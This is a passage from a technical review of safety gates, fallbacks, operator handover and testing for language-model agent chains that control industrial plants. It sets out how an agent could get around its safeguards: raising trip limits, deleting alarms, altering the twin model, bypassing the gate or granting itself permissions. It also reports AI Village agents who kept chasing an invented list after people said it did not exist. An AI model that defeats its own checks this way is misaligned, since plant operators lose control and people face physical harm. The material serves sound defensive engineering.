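The 318 useful blocks are weaker evidence for the gate than they seem, because at least 263 of them came from the misplaced limit. Only 56 blocks had another cause, and one of those ended a run, so at most 55 of them were useful. When the misplaced limit caused a useful block, the gate improved control largely by accident. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run for three of the disturbances, which amounted to switching the agent off.

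Rosenthal first recommends keeping the target slightly inside the limit. A target of 98.9% would leave a margin of 0.1 points, more than the largest offset in the study. This should prevent most needless blocks, but it might also let through many of the harmful proposals that the gate had caught by accident. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test after moving a target or limit, which Rosenthal has not yet done.

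The gate also guarantees less than its perfect detection rate suggests. Rosenthal calculated that rate from margins the gate itself had recorded, and says the calculation checks only whether the log is consistent. The forecast also came from an exact copy of the simulated plant, as in *OperAItor*.

### Filters that trust a weaker forecast

The neuro-agentic framework by Gopali and colleagues needs less knowledge of the plant because it replaces the digital twin with TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. TimesFM predicts a tank's level from past readings, without any new action. If the forecast exceeds the limit, a language model proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Software then subtracts the claimed drainage from the forecast:

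new forecast = old forecast − drain rate × number of steps drained

If the forecast is 1,050 millimetres and the proposal drains 20 millimetres a step for ten steps, the forecast after the tenth step becomes 850 millimetres. The software chooses the proposal with the lowest peak, or does nothing if no proposal lowers the peak.

This test checks arithmetic more than physics. The forecasting model doesn't predict how the valve will respond, so the test treats a jammed valve the same as a working one. The published checks also set no minimum level. They allow the level to change by up to 60 millimetres a step for 50 steps, or 3,000 millimetres in total, although it normally stays between 500 and 800 millimetres.

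The framework prevented 5 of 15 predicted overflows, while versions with two other forecasting networks prevented 4 and 2. The data came from a recording, so "prevented" means only that the adjusted forecast stayed below the limit. In ten of the trials, the simulated attack was a drifting or noisy sensor, and draining would probably be the wrong response because the water level hadn't actually risen.

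Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, apply a filter to changes in the controller itself. Roll-to-roll machines pass a long strip of material, such as film for flexible electronics, over a series of rollers, and incorrect tension can wrinkle or damage it. A language-model agent proposes new controller settings. The filter approves them only if a simulation shows that

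- motor commands stay within limits on their size and rate of change
- the new settings perform better than the current ones
- the worst error stays below a tolerance when the machine's properties vary somewhat.

The third test is useful because it allows for an imperfect model. But the filter can only be as good as its simulation, which another agent builds from operating data. To test the framework, Li and colleagues used one simulation for design and another as the "real" machine, with 50% more friction and different values for several other properties. The first controller had a tension error of 0.38 newtons in the design simulation and 2.36 on the "real" machine. Two rounds of approved changes reduced the error on the "real" machine to 1.04, compared with 1.62 for MPC. The framework recovered well from a bad model, but the sixfold increase in error appeared only after deployment. On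 a physical machine, that first run could have damaged the material.

### Letting fixed selectors settle conflicts

A designer can also avoid forecasts. *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) describes a system in which each control loop has its own language-model agent and fixed selectors resolve conflicts between the agents. Nogueira and Skogestad tested it on the ventilation of a dairy barn over a four-day scenario, using Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card.

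A selector passes on either the largest or the smallest of its inputs. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains the method on a similar barn with conventional controllers. Normally the fan runs at 50%. More ventilation removes carbon dioxide and heat, while less keeps the barn warm in winter. Since clean air has priority over warmth, the rule is

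fan speed = max(CO₂ request, cooling request, min(50%, warmth request))

Suppose that, on a freezing day, the warmth controller requests 20%, the CO₂ controller requests 70%, and the cooling controller requests nothing. The selectors first take the minimum of 50% and 20%, which is 20%, and then the maximum of 20% and 70%, which is 70%. The fan therefore runs at 70%, and the barn gets colder. The order of the selectors always gives this result, whatever explanation an agent writes.

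Nogueira and Skogestad can therefore guarantee that every conflict is settled according to the chosen priorities, but not that the agents' requests are correct. If the CO₂ agent mistakenly requested 10%, the rule would select 20%, and the air would get worse. They also tested using a language model to settle conflicts, but the guarantee no longer holds in that case unless fixed selectors still make the final choice.

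A safer variation lets the language model choose only settings that can be wrong without making the plant unsafe. In *PID is the future of Advanced Control* (2026), Skogestad describes a furnace with two controllers, one that holds the product at 500°C and one that keeps the furnace below 700°C. The fuel valve receives the smaller of their two requests. A designer could let an agent choose the product temperature and leave the 700°C limit to the conventional controller. Then no request from the agent could raise the fuel above what the limit controller allows. In the tank, a second controller could likewise use an independent level gauge to limit the inlet valve as the level approaches 80%.

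Skogestad warns that noisy measurements can cause selectors to chatter, and that theorists have not settled when such switching networks are stable. Still, industry has used selectors for more than 60 years, and Skogestad reports that they work well with proper design.

The designs differ mainly in what engineers have to trust:

| Design | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The safe controller takes over while it can still recover | Correct region of attraction and plant state |
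| Rosenthal's gate | No accepted target breaks the nine limits in a 30-minute forecast | Exact plant model, working controllers, constant feed |
| Neuro-agentic framework | Any chosen drain lowers the forecast peak | True readings, and a valve that drains as claimed |
| Roll-to-roll filter | Approved settings pass three tests in simulation | A simulation close enough to the machine |
| Fixed selectors | Conflicts follow a fixed order of priority | Correct requests, measurements and priorities |

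### When conventional control is the better choice

Rosenthal's results suggest using conventional control for holding a known target. At the normal operating point, placing the agent directly over the PID controllers gave errors about two to eight times as large as leaving those controllers alone. Rosenthal recommends MPC as the default, with a gated language model only for choosing new targets when the plant is far from the conditions MPC's model describes. Nobody has yet tested the full combination.

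Skogestad makes a broader case for simple controllers. PID loops with selectors can handle most operating limits with very little modelling, while MPC needs a dynamic model of the whole process, which is expensive to build and maintain. Machine learning needs data from large, varied changes to the plant, which operators rarely make. Skogestad has spent decades developing these simple control methods and is not a neutral judge, but concedes that MPC can be better, and even simpler, when many valves and limits interact.

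Selectors are enough for a single tank with one valve and a ranked list of limits. Model predictive control suits a column with several interacting valves and a good process model. A language model is worth considering when the right target depends on information those methods can't use, such as a maintenance note, or when plant conditions change too much for the existing process model. Even then, engineers should compare it with an improved conventional controller, not only with the one already installed.

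### Keeping the limits out of the agents' reach

A gate bounds the agents only if they can't change it. An agent with the wrong access could defeat the tank's protection in several ways without sending a single bad command to the valve:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the trip from 90% to 99% | With the inlet fully open, the tank overflows 20 seconds after the trip level, perhaps before the valve has closed |
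| Raise the alarm from 80% to 95% | The operator gets no warning before the trip |
| Set the twin's pump to 6 litres a second instead of 5 | With the valve in a fixed position, a 30-minute forecast is 18 points too low |
| Rescale the level sensor so that a full tank reads 80% | A reading of 60% means that the tank is 75% full |

An agent could make such a change without a hostile aim. If its task is to avoid a trip, it could do so by raising the trip level or by removing an alarm that keeps interrupting the recovery.

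Wan and colleagues note that if an agent can bypass the gate and write to the equipment directly some of the time, its bad actions get through at that rate, however good the gate is. A rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence has the same effect, because the model can always report high confidence. Agents can safely add restrictions, since they only shrink the set of allowed actions. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) applies this principle to business agents. Fixed code enforces hard limits, such as a minimum price, and rules learned from past failures can add to those limits but never override them.

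In a plant, the gate should run on a computer that the agents can't write to, and engineers should be able to change it only through accounts that no agent can use. The gate should read the plant's state from the instruments, not from the agents' messages, and write its own log. The safety instrumented system needs even stricter separation, with its own sensors, logic and valves.

Agents can also influence a gate without access to its code. In Rosenthal's study, the gate replaced rejected targets with ones it had previously accepted from the agent, so the agent's drift changed what the gate did after a rejection. In the roll-to-roll design, an agent periodically rebuilds the simulation that the filter uses, and a mistake in the rebuild could let unsafe settings pass. An engineer should test each new version of the simulation against fresh plant data before the filter uses it.

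### When the valve does not move

An interlock only sends a command, so even a perfectly protected one can't close a stuck valve. If the tank's inlet valve jams fully open, water keeps entering at 10 litres a second after the interlock trips at 90% full, while the pump removes only 5 litres a second. The tank overflows 200 seconds after the trip.

The tank needs a second way to stop the flow, such as a separate shut-off valve, because no improvement to the agents or the gate can close a jammed valve. If each valve fails to close once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as dirt in the pipe, both fail about once in 900. Engineers also need to test the valves regularly and measure their actual positions, because a jam can go unnoticed until the interlock tries to close the valve. The gate should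 use those measured positions in its forecasts so it doesn't approve a plan that depends on a jammed valve.

The quality of the agents still matters, because the protective system fails more often if it has to act more often:

rate of accidents = rate of trips × chance that the protection fails

If the only shut-off valve fails once in 100 attempts, a chain that causes a trip every month leads to an overflow about every eight years. A chain that causes a trip every ten years leads to an overflow about every thousand years.

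## Setting time limits, fallbacks and handover to operators

A command can be correct, permitted and physically possible, and still fail because it arrives after the trip. A designer can check for this with a subtraction:

spare time = time to trip − detection − reasoning − checking − plant response

Time to trip is the time from the start of the fault to the protective shutdown if nobody intervenes. Plant response is the delay between a command and its effect on the quantity that would cause the trip. If the spare time is negative, the command is too late to prevent the shutdown.

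### Seven minutes to save a column

The fastest single fault in *OperAItor* is a failed reflux pump. It starts at minute 10, and without intervention the bottom tray of the distillation column runs nearly dry and trips the plant at minute 16.9. That leaves 414 seconds to respond. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave about 294 seconds for the rest of the response.

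Vyas and Mercangöz recorded how long each decision took, on average, in seconds:

| Model and mode | Unchecked | LLM judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 21 | 29 | 167 | 42 | 143 |
| GPT-5 nano, one decision per fault | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

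GPT-5 nano with the T0 to T3 gates takes 28 seconds, which would leave about 266 seconds for the spare pump to refill the column. Qwen3 8B with the digital twin, running on the researchers' own graphics card, averaged 336 seconds, so its command would arrive about 42 seconds after the plant had stopped. Three other combinations in the table are also too slow.

The comparison is rough because the averages cover all 20 scenarios, and a failed pump may need less reasoning than most faults. Detection could also be faster, since an alarm can start a decision in the one-decision mode. If a pump alarm sounded at once, Qwen3 would finish with 78 seconds left. That might still not be enough, because reflux enters at the top of the column and the trip depends on the bottom tray. A designer should allow time for the slowest decisions, but the study reports only averages.

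The published stop counts don't include stops that late commands would have caused, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the plant's clock while the agents worked. Qwen3 with the twin had seven stops, probably in the seven condenser and drum-leak scenarios where most settings failed. Two other scenarios include a failed reflux pump, so the count could well have been nine if the clock had kept running.

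The best way to save time depends on which step is slowest. For GPT-5 nano with the twin, simulation took about 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions, so a faster simulation would help more than a faster model. With the local models, a single call took between 22 and 115 seconds. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends local models or stored answers for fast processes because a cloud model adds network delay, but in *OperAItor* the cloud model was by far the fastest. A local model is quicker only if the plant buys powerful enough hardware, though it keeps working when the internet connection fails.

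Other faults allow far more time. The drum leak takes 36 minutes from onset to trip, the failed feed pump 71 and the restricted hydrogen vent 168. A chain that needs six minutes could handle any of these, but a reflux pump failure needs a fixed rule, which doesn't require a language model, to start the spare as soon as the main pump stops.

During a real fault, nobody knows the exact time to trip. *OperAItor*'s monitor estimates it by dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change. If the tank from the earlier sections is at 70% and rising by 0.05 percentage points a second, the 90% trip is 400 seconds away. The estimate fails when a controller masks the fault. If the level sensor slowly drifts low, the controller holds the reading at 60%, so the measured rate of change is zero and the estimate is infinite while the tank fills. Vyas and Mercangöz treat the figure as a diagnostic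 aid, not a validated prediction. A safer rule is to use the shorter of this estimate and a worst-case time engineers have worked out for each fault.

### Retries and stale decisions

Every rejected proposal uses up part of the budget. *OperAItor* allows four proposals per decision, however much time is left. A limit based on time would be better:

attempts = (time left − time the fallback needs) / slowest attempt, rounded down

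Suppose 294 seconds remain and the fallback needs 90 of them to take effect. That leaves 204 seconds for the chain, which is enough for three attempts if each can take up to 60 seconds, but only one if each can take up to 110.

The tutorial notes that rule-based checks take little enough computation to allow many retries, while simulations do not. It suggests limiting how often the same kind of failure can recur instead of counting attempts. An agent that has twice asked for a temperature the saturated cooling system can't reach will probably do so again, so the chain should stop there. Paperwork errors should be allowed more retries. In *OperAItor*'s one-decision mode, an agent that corrects its record without changing the commands gets a recheck, and the software does not treat the corrected version as a new intervention.

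The plant's state also changes while the agents work. In the 336 seconds Qwen3 needed, the tank's level could change by almost 17 points, and a reading that expires after 60 seconds would be stale before the chain finished. Since a slow chain could never act if every input had to be fresh at the end, the proposal can instead list the conditions it depends on, such as "valid while the level reads 43% to 47% and the inlet valve is 45% to 55% open". Just before writing the setpoint, fixed code reads the instruments again and discards the proposal if those conditions no longer hold. If approval relied on a forecast, the code should also rerun the forecast from the new readings.

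Commands need an expiry time too. Suppose the chain runs out of time and the fallback shuts the tank's inlet. Ten seconds later, a delayed command raises the setpoint to 78%, and the inlet opens again. To prevent this, the code that writes setpoints should reject any command from a decision that has already closed.

### Choosing a fallback

No single fallback is safe for every fault. Most of the cases below come from *OperAItor*; the tank supplies the others.

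| Fallback | Where it is safe | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last accepted target | The language model's server fails while the tank is healthy, and the controller keeps the level at 60% | The tank leaks 5 litres a second, and the controller opens the inlet fully to feed the leak |
| Take no new action | The reactor heater sticks at full power; an interlock responds and the plant keeps running | The reflux pump fails, and the plant stops in under seven minutes |
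| Move to a reduced rate | The reflux drum leaks; less feed, with a higher temperature target at the top of the column, saves enough liquid | The hydrogen vent loses capacity; repeated feed cuts and pressure changes leave the drum short of liquid |
| Shut down | The condenser loses cooling, and no single permitted action keeps the plant within its limits | Reactor pressure is high, and stopping the feed first removes something that absorbs heat |
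| Call an operator | The hydrogen vent loses capacity, with nearly three hours to the trip | The reflux pump fails, and the chain calls only after 336 seconds of its own attempts |

After a rejection, Rosenthal's gate holds the last accepted target. This often has the same effect as taking no new action, but if an operator has changed the setpoint in the meantime, restoring the chain's last target overwrites the operator's choice. Taking no new action can also cause a problem. If the chain has raised a setpoint for a short test, the setpoint stays raised, so fixed code with a timer should reverse every temporary change.

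The order of steps in a shutdown matters. When *OperAItor*'s reactor reaches 4.00 bar, an interlock stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running, because the fresh feed absorbs heat. The next interlock cuts the feed to 40% at 4.35 bar. A chain that closed everything at once could raise the pressure further.

Engineers can choose a fallback for each fault in advance and store it with the latest time at which it still works. When the chain can't identify the fault, the fallback has to be tolerable under every likely cause. For the level reading that fell to 45% in one second, that means holding the valve at 50% rather than holding the setpoint. This does no harm if the sensor has slipped. If the tank really is at 45% and leaking 5 litres a second, it takes 15 minutes to empty, so someone has time to check it.

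The system should call the operator when the detector confirms the fault, while the agent chain is still working. For the reflux pump, this gives the operator 294 seconds to respond instead of none.

### What the operator needs to see

An operator who takes over has probably not been following the fault closely, and may have only minutes to catch up. For the tank, a useful handover would show:

- **Time left:** 15 minutes until the tank is empty if it is leaking; no deadline if the sensor has slipped.
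- **Current state:** inlet valve held at 50%, automatic level control off.
- **Evidence:** level reading fell 15 points in one second; drain meter reads zero.
- **Already tried:** setpoint of 78%, rejected because the tank would trip if the sensor has slipped.
- **Next check:** read the gauge on the tank.

The second line is easy to leave out, but without it an operator could think the controller is still regulating the level and wait for a correction that never comes.

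A chat window is a poor substitute for trend displays. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a language-model assistant or a dashboard for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. People with the assistant reported less mental effort overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder. Neither group was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that people can ask questions and still see an overview and check the evidence. The tasks were static, whereas a plant changes while the operator reads, so a display that stays visible probably matters even more in a control room.

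### Approving what the chain recommends

Many designs rely on a person to approve each command. In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues keep people involved whenever an action would affect a simulated reactor's behaviour. They also acknowledge limits on what operators can see and how much they can take in at once.

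Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it, makes approval a weaker safeguard. According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice, as an operator would by approving the 78% setpoint, and to miss problems that the system did not flag, such as a slow sensor drift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of mistake from aviation and monitoring tasks, and notes that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

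Operators may not review carefully during a plant upset. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load. The effect of time pressure alone is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-aided pathology, reports conflicting results that may depend on the task.

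*Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. "The level fell 15 points, so the tank is leaking" sounds convincing but gives the operator nothing to check, whereas the operator can verify "A leak would show on the drain meter, which reads zero" in a few seconds. The operator also needs the raw readings. Without them, the approval is another check that depends on the chain's own summary and shares its mistakes.

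Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. An operator could enter "leak", "sensor fault" or "unsure" before the display reveals the chain's diagnosis. An operator with nearly three hours to deal with a restricted vent has time for this step, but one with four minutes to save a column may not, so responses to the fastest faults should not depend on human approval.

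Most of this evidence comes from outside process control. Misra and colleagues say that ADMITBench's technical checks cannot establish whether advice works well for people in a real control room, and that alarm fatigue, automation bias and operators' awareness of the plant need to be studied with operators and reviewed at each site.

### Keeping people able to run the plant

A chain that works well also gives operators less practice at handling faults. Suppose a plant has 20 significant faults a year and four crews, so each crew handles about five. If the chain resolves 90% of them, each crew handles one every two years, and it will usually be one that was too hard for the chain.

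Many industrial security practitioners already don't know whether their plants could manage without central control systems. The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 of them whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report on protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, also includes the 15% figure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

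The survey measured people's opinions about their plants, not actual performance, and it did not ask about language-model agents. Its manual mode is also harder than most handovers from a chain, because the central control system is unavailable too. When a chain hands over control, the automatic loops normally keep running and the operator only has to choose targets. But a cyberattack could disable the chain and the central control system together, and a plant whose only fallback is to call the operator would then depend on skills that few sites are sure they have.

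The figures also do not show that manual skill is declining. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident, but an organisation can have such a plan and still be unable to run by hand for two days.

Security leaders seem more confident than practitioners. In a separate SANS survey, every leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office computer systems were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many leaders answered. Seven vendors, several of which sell network-monitoring tools, sponsored the practitioners' survey.

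The results also show that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Among leaders, 83% said their exercises must include office IT security staff, but only 58% said the same of plant managers and frontline operators. Among practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A plant that installs a chain should therefore schedule regular shifts on which operators handle simulated faults with the chain switched off, and should include the night-shift operators who would have to do this in a real fault.

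## Testing the chain and judging whether it is fit for use

The chain needs its own tests before anyone gives it write access, because drills with the chain switched off test only the operators. Testing starts with a written list of what could go wrong at each handoff, which determines which faults to inject later.

### Five questions for every handoff

Process engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for dangers in a plant. A team divides the plant into sections, such as single pipes, and applies guide words like "no", "more" and "reverse" to each. For "reverse flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent it.

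A team can examine an agent chain the same way, looking at handoffs instead of pipes. For each handoff, the team asks what would happen if the message were missing, late, wrong, stale or forged. The tank's six stages have five handoffs, so there are 25 questions.

Suppose the level sensor slips and reads 15 points low, and the chain responds by lowering the setpoint from 60% to 45%. The answers for that command are:

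| The command is | Result in the tank | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller fills the tank to a true 75%, with no alarm | Fixed code holds the valve at 50% and calls the operator |
| Late by five minutes | The true level climbs to about 67%, then returns to 60% | The code that writes setpoints rereads the level first |
| Wrong (78%) | The tank trips within 10 to 20 minutes | The gate rejects setpoints above 65% |
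| Stale (a technician has already repaired the sensor) | The true level falls to 45% | The command has an expiry time |
| Forged (65%) | The gate accepts it, and the true level rises to 80% with no alarm | The code rejects unsigned commands |

(The 67% ignores the controller's running total, which would raise it somewhat.)

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Suppose a command to correct a tank's level is valid only while the level reads 43% to 47%. If the command arrives late, when the level reads 52%, the code discards it even though the correction would still have helped. The system must then rely on the safeguard for a missing command.

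"Wrong" takes the most thought, because an accurate message can still mislead. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example from a power grid. One agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. A second agent reads this as "repaired" and tells the public to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes another blackout. The team should ask how else the receiver could interpret each message. It should also consider each wrong message together with a checker that makes the same mistake, because considering one failure at a time would miss that combination.

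### The Gradient Institute's advice

The 2025 paper from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, identifies six ways a group of agents can fail even if each agent works well alone. The examples here apply these failures to a plant.

| Failure mode | Example in a control chain |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A false leak diagnosis becomes a reason to add water |
| Communication failure | One agent writes "stable" and another reads "repaired" |
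| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same model all misread the same trend |
| Conformity bias | A validator drops a correct objection because the other agents agree |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent leaves out a reading because it has no good model of what the next agent needs |
| Mixed-motive dynamics | An agent that saves energy keeps undoing the changes of an agent that raises output |

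Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, so that early failures do little damage. A plant could adapt them like this:

1. **Simulation.** The chain controls a simulated tank.
2. **Sandbox.** The chain works with real controllers connected to a simulated process.
3. **Pilot.** The chain proposes setpoints for one real tank, and an operator approves each one.
4. **Full use with monitoring.** The chain writes setpoints within fixed limits.

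According to the paper, the extra supervision in a pilot can hide failures that appear once people step back. To reduce this risk, the plant can record a failure of the chain each time an operator corrects a proposal, even if nothing went wrong in the tank. Between the sandbox and the pilot, the chain could also run with read-only access to live data. That would test its diagnoses on real sensor noise, but not the effects of its actions.

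*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. A chain that belongs entirely to one plant owner is the easiest case, because the owner can impose every control. If the chain exchanges messages with a supplier's agent, the owner can no longer inspect everything that affects the chain.

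For a chain with one owner, the report suggests controls such as fixed message formats, checks on each stage's output, a final check against the original task, a mix of models, and people with the authority to stop the agents. It also suggests asking whether the task needs an autonomous agent.

Some of the report's advice needs adjusting for an industrial plant. The report ranks fixed message formats among the most effective ways to stop cascading errors and cites Barrak's study, but the largest gain in that study probably came from something else. The report also suggests returning the agents to an earlier saved state after an error, which resets the software but doesn't undo physical changes in a tank.

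### Running the tests

The 2026 report recommends injecting faults where agents meet each other and their tools, then measuring whether the whole system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The 25 questions supply the faults. A full programme also needs tests of the design itself:

| Test | Set-up for the tank | Result that counts against the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a fault at each handoff | Change 60% to 45% in one message while the instruments stay correct | The wrong value reaches the controller |
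| Remove one stage at a time | Run without the filter, then without the LLM judge | Results are just as good without the stage |
| Compare with a single agent | Give one agent the same evidence and computing budget | The single agent does as well |
| Compare with conventional control | Add a fixed rule that holds the valve after an impossible jump in level | The rule does as well |
| Use a mismatched twin | The twin's pump draws 5 litres a second, the "real" one 4.5 | The gate accepts commands that cause a trip |
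| Keep the clock running | Advance the tank by as many seconds as the agents take | Commands arrive after the trip |
| Repeat each run | Use the same fault many times, with small changes in prompt wording | The outcome varies |

Most of the injected faults should be plausible wrong values, because in *OrchestraBench* these did far more damage than an obvious tool failure. The tests also need periods when the plant is running normally, and faults where the chain should leave the plant alone. Otherwise, a chain that interferes too often will score well.

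Tests with a running clock don't have to happen in real time. If the agents take 28 seconds, the software advances the simulated tank by 28 seconds before applying their command. *OperAItor* paused its clock, used an exact twin and ran each combination once, so its results don't show the effects of delay, errors in the twin or variation between runs.

Some test runs should last for days. The 2026 report describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A control chain with a shared memory could preserve a false report of a leak in the same way, and a 30-minute test would not reveal the problem.

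People who supervise the chain need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known bad proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the 2025 paper, they also propose timing how long a manager takes to trace a bad plan back to the first wrong number. A tank operator who needs 15 minutes to find the false level reading is too slow if the trip comes after ten.

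### How many runs are enough

If a chain fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
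| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below 1% to 473. The team has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the record looks good will overstate its confidence.

Running each of the tank's 25 fault cases 299 times takes 7,475 runs. GPT-5 nano with the T0 to T3 gates averages 28 seconds per decision, so this would take about 58 hours of computing. That is manageable for simulation, and the runs can be done in parallel.

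The formula covers only the faults and conditions in the test. If a chain always mishandles a fault that nobody included, more repeats of the other faults won't reveal it. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying failure rates from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is a poorer guide to the real system. If the chain had no failures in testing, the factor should be applied to the upper limit on the failure rate, because multiplying the observed rate of zero would still give zero.

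Suppose a plant has 20 faults a year, every bad response calls for a trip, and one trip in 100 fails. With an illustrative safety factor of 5, 299 clean runs support a bad-response rate of at most 5%. At that limit, the plant would have one trip a year and an overflow about once a century. After only 20 clean runs, the limit is 70%, or 14 trips a year and an overflow about every seven years. An overflow once a century may be acceptable for a tank of water but not for a tank of acid beside a road.

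### When the test itself is faulty

A long run of clean results can also come from a broken test. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety layer for simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply runs. These tasks are very different from process control, but the testing problems are similar.

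The layer tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world. Three monitors then check where people, goods and data may go, whether steps happen in the right order and on time, and the text in the records. The researchers removed monitors to measure what each contributed. All nine hand-written attacks on the evacuation agent succeeded without monitors, seven succeeded with one monitor, and between three and five succeeded with two. None succeeded with all three monitors and the strictest setting.

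Nine tests are too few to show much. Using a two-sided interval, Kekatos and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 29.9% (the formula above gives 28%). They therefore generated 400 random variations for each of the two planning tasks.

The new tests quickly showed that the software looked for permission under one name when an agent opened a data channel and under another when an agent sent a record directly. The hand-written attack had no permission under either name, so both lookups correctly failed and the mismatch stayed hidden. In the generated tests, some agents had permission to open a channel, and the layer wrongly refused all 33 of them. After the researchers fixed this, the layer missed no attacks and refused no legitimate sequences in the generated tests.

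They also found several defects in the test harness, the software that runs and scores the tests. Each could invalidate a run without producing an error message. In a plant test, a harness that can't parse an agent's command might record "no action" and score the run as safe. A harness might also never switch on the simulated fault.

Control runs with known outcomes can catch such defects. In one run, the team disconnects the chain and forces the inlet fully open, and the tank must trip after ten minutes. In another, the team switches off the gate and enters a deliberately bad setpoint, and the harness must report a failure. If the tank doesn't trip or the harness doesn't report a failure, the team should set aside the results until it finds out why.

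Kekatos and colleagues also found gaps in the safety layer. Three tools could place a medical record somewhere without passing the location check, and an agent could grant itself permission that it was supposed to get from someone else. The researchers now test every tool that can place a record by trying to put one in a forbidden location. The equivalent test for the tank is to list every route to the inlet valve, including the setpoint, manual mode and any stored recipe, and try to overfill the tank through each one.

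In 400 further simulated missions with a simple scripted planner, the safety layer cut rule violations from 77% to none, but it also cut successful deliveries from 100% to 85%. In every lost delivery, no permitted destination was within reach, so refusing was correct. A plant assessor needs to examine blocked commands in the same way, because a blocked command might have been dangerous or might have been the only one that would have saved the plant.

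### What guidance, standards and law ask for

No official document yet gives an assessor a complete test for a chain of agents. The closest is the voluntary guidance on operational technology that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. It recommends that operators test first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems with hardware connected, and only then in production. It also recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and adding AI failures to existing safety procedures.

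The guidance describes language models as typically working at the business level, perhaps on data exported from the plant, but a chain that changes setpoints works much closer to the equipment. The guidance mentions cascading failure but doesn't explain how to test messages between agents or how many test runs to do. An operator can partly make up for this by treating each agent as a separate component, so that the required logs include every handoff.

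In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The guide is about introducing agents into "IT environments", according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. It therefore adds to the 2025 guidance but does not replace it for plants.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, covers the equipment that has to work when the chain fails. It requires engineers to analyse hazards, decide how much each protective function must reduce the risk, and keep those functions sufficiently independent of ordinary control. Unless an ordinary control system itself meets the standard, an assessor can't assume that it creates a dangerous demand on the protection less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). This limit would presumably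 apply to a chain that writes setpoints.

Even that figure is hard to support for a chain. At 20 faults a year, the chain could fail on at most 0.44% of them, and demonstrating this would take about 680 test runs without a failure, before any safety factor. The standard gives no method for estimating the failure rate of a language model, whose errors depend on the wording of its input and can change when the model is updated.

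ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that can only affect one indirectly. A setpoint chain outside the SIS belongs in the second category. The report sets no requirements, but a planned companion, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add them. The 2024 report concentrates on AI components and their development, so an assessor still needs a separate method for errors that grow between agents.

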